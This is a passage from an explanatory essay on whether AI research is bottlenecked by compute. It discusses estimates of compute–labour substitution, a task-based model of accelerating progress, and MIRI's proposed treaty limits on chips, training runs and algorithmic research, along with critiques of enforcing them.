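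The frontier-experiments version has a more serious weakness, because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation went to research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although the model is supposed to help explain that number. They admit that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so a close fit is partly a result of how the equation was set up.

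Greenblatt and Mallen, who work on AI safety, reach a view between these extremes. Greenblatt guesses, partly from answers to informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of the computation would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This corresponds to σ = 1 and the formula

progress ∝ computation^0.4 × labour^0.6

A thousand times as much labour on the same hardware would then speed up research about 63-fold. He estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could sustain an accelerating feedback loop. A commenter objected that hardware, spending and algorithms had always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly outpace the other two.

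*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* offers a new model but doesn't settle the value of σ. Its author, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, treats research as a set of tasks. In his model, AI progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware only if it both lets AI take over more of the tasks and reduces the computation each task needs. Without the first, people become the bottleneck, and without the second, the hardware can't run enough AI researchers.

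Tadepalli finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough for progress to accelerate, but that the efficiency gains are borderline. Each doubling of accumulated research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and acceleration requires efficiency to at least double. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of cases, a figure he warns is not a probability. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, and it accelerated in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of computation for experiments, the obstacle that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

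The practical importance of the claim about existing computers depends heavily on whether experiments limit AI research. Suppose today's largest computers could run a superhuman mind with the right program. If AIs doing research can substitute for computation, a company with reasonably good AI could set many copies to work and find the program without waiting for new chips. Many powerful AIs would then appear very suddenly on the surplus hardware that Sandberg and Shulman described. If experiments are the bottleneck, finding the program may take decades, and the claim would be true but have little effect on anyone until then.

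A high value of σ therefore makes even the mildest version of the claim urgent. A low value reduces that urgency only if the search for the algorithm requires experiments near the frontier, and a search for one that works on a small machine may not require them.

### Limits on chips and on research

Yudkowsky still expects AI to need much less hardware eventually, and this affects the policies he supports. In 2025 he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book's online supplement includes *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, which suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, chips that then cost at least $30,000 each.

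The argument for the number is that nobody knows the safe limit, and that setting it too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low hampers a few people's projects. The number isn't based on a calculation of what a dangerous AI needs. The page also calls for a ban on research because, it says, AI won't always need huge amounts of computing power. Even if people stopped building new language models, they could study the existing ones and learn enough about intelligence to invent more efficient algorithms.

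Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, turned similar ideas into a draft agreement between governments, led by the United States and China. It sets four main rules for computing power:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP is unrestricted.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

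At peak speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone who broke the rules with an unmonitored set of chips would therefore need at least two years to reach the prohibited level.

The draft also restricts research on more capable general AI, because better algorithms could make up for the limits on computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two and a half years one H100 could do what takes 16 today. At 20-fold a year, Scher's own central estimate for developers who are catching up, this would take less than one year. Consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and the drafters think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

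They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could come with little warning. They accept that an approach other than deep learning would probably need far less computation, and that their limits on chips would stop working if such an approach succeeded.

The training run that Byrnes estimates, 2 × 10²² FLOP, would need approval under the draft, but it is one-fiftieth of the level that the draft prohibits, and 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it secretly in about two weeks. If his figures are right, the limits on chips would barely slow the development of a brain-like AI, and the agreement would depend almost entirely on the restrictions on research.

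To enforce the restrictions on research, governments would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The drafters acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea and that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement.

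Byrnes shares their fears about superintelligence but thinks restrictions of this kind are hopeless. He thinks the dangerous work is researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, and he considers government regulation of this too unlikely to be worth discussing. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway before the courts struck the restrictions down. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the new method is known.

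The book's supplement compared H100s with ordinary processors to show that the limit on chips would affect few people. A reader objected that the fair comparison is with gaming cards, which are much closer to H100s in power. A contributor to that part of the supplement partly agreed. He thought an H100 was probably less than ten times as good as the best consumer card, and said that a treaty might have to cover such cards, though banning ordinary laptops would be far too costly.

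Limits on chips could even speed up the search for an algorithm that needs little computation. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that companies that could no longer buy larger data centres would have to invent better methods. Barnett, who also helped to write the draft agreement, considers it plausible that strict limits would push researchers towards ideas that take less computation to develop and are more useful for small systems. Researchers who had lost access to large computers could then produce much of the work that makes old or small ones more capable.
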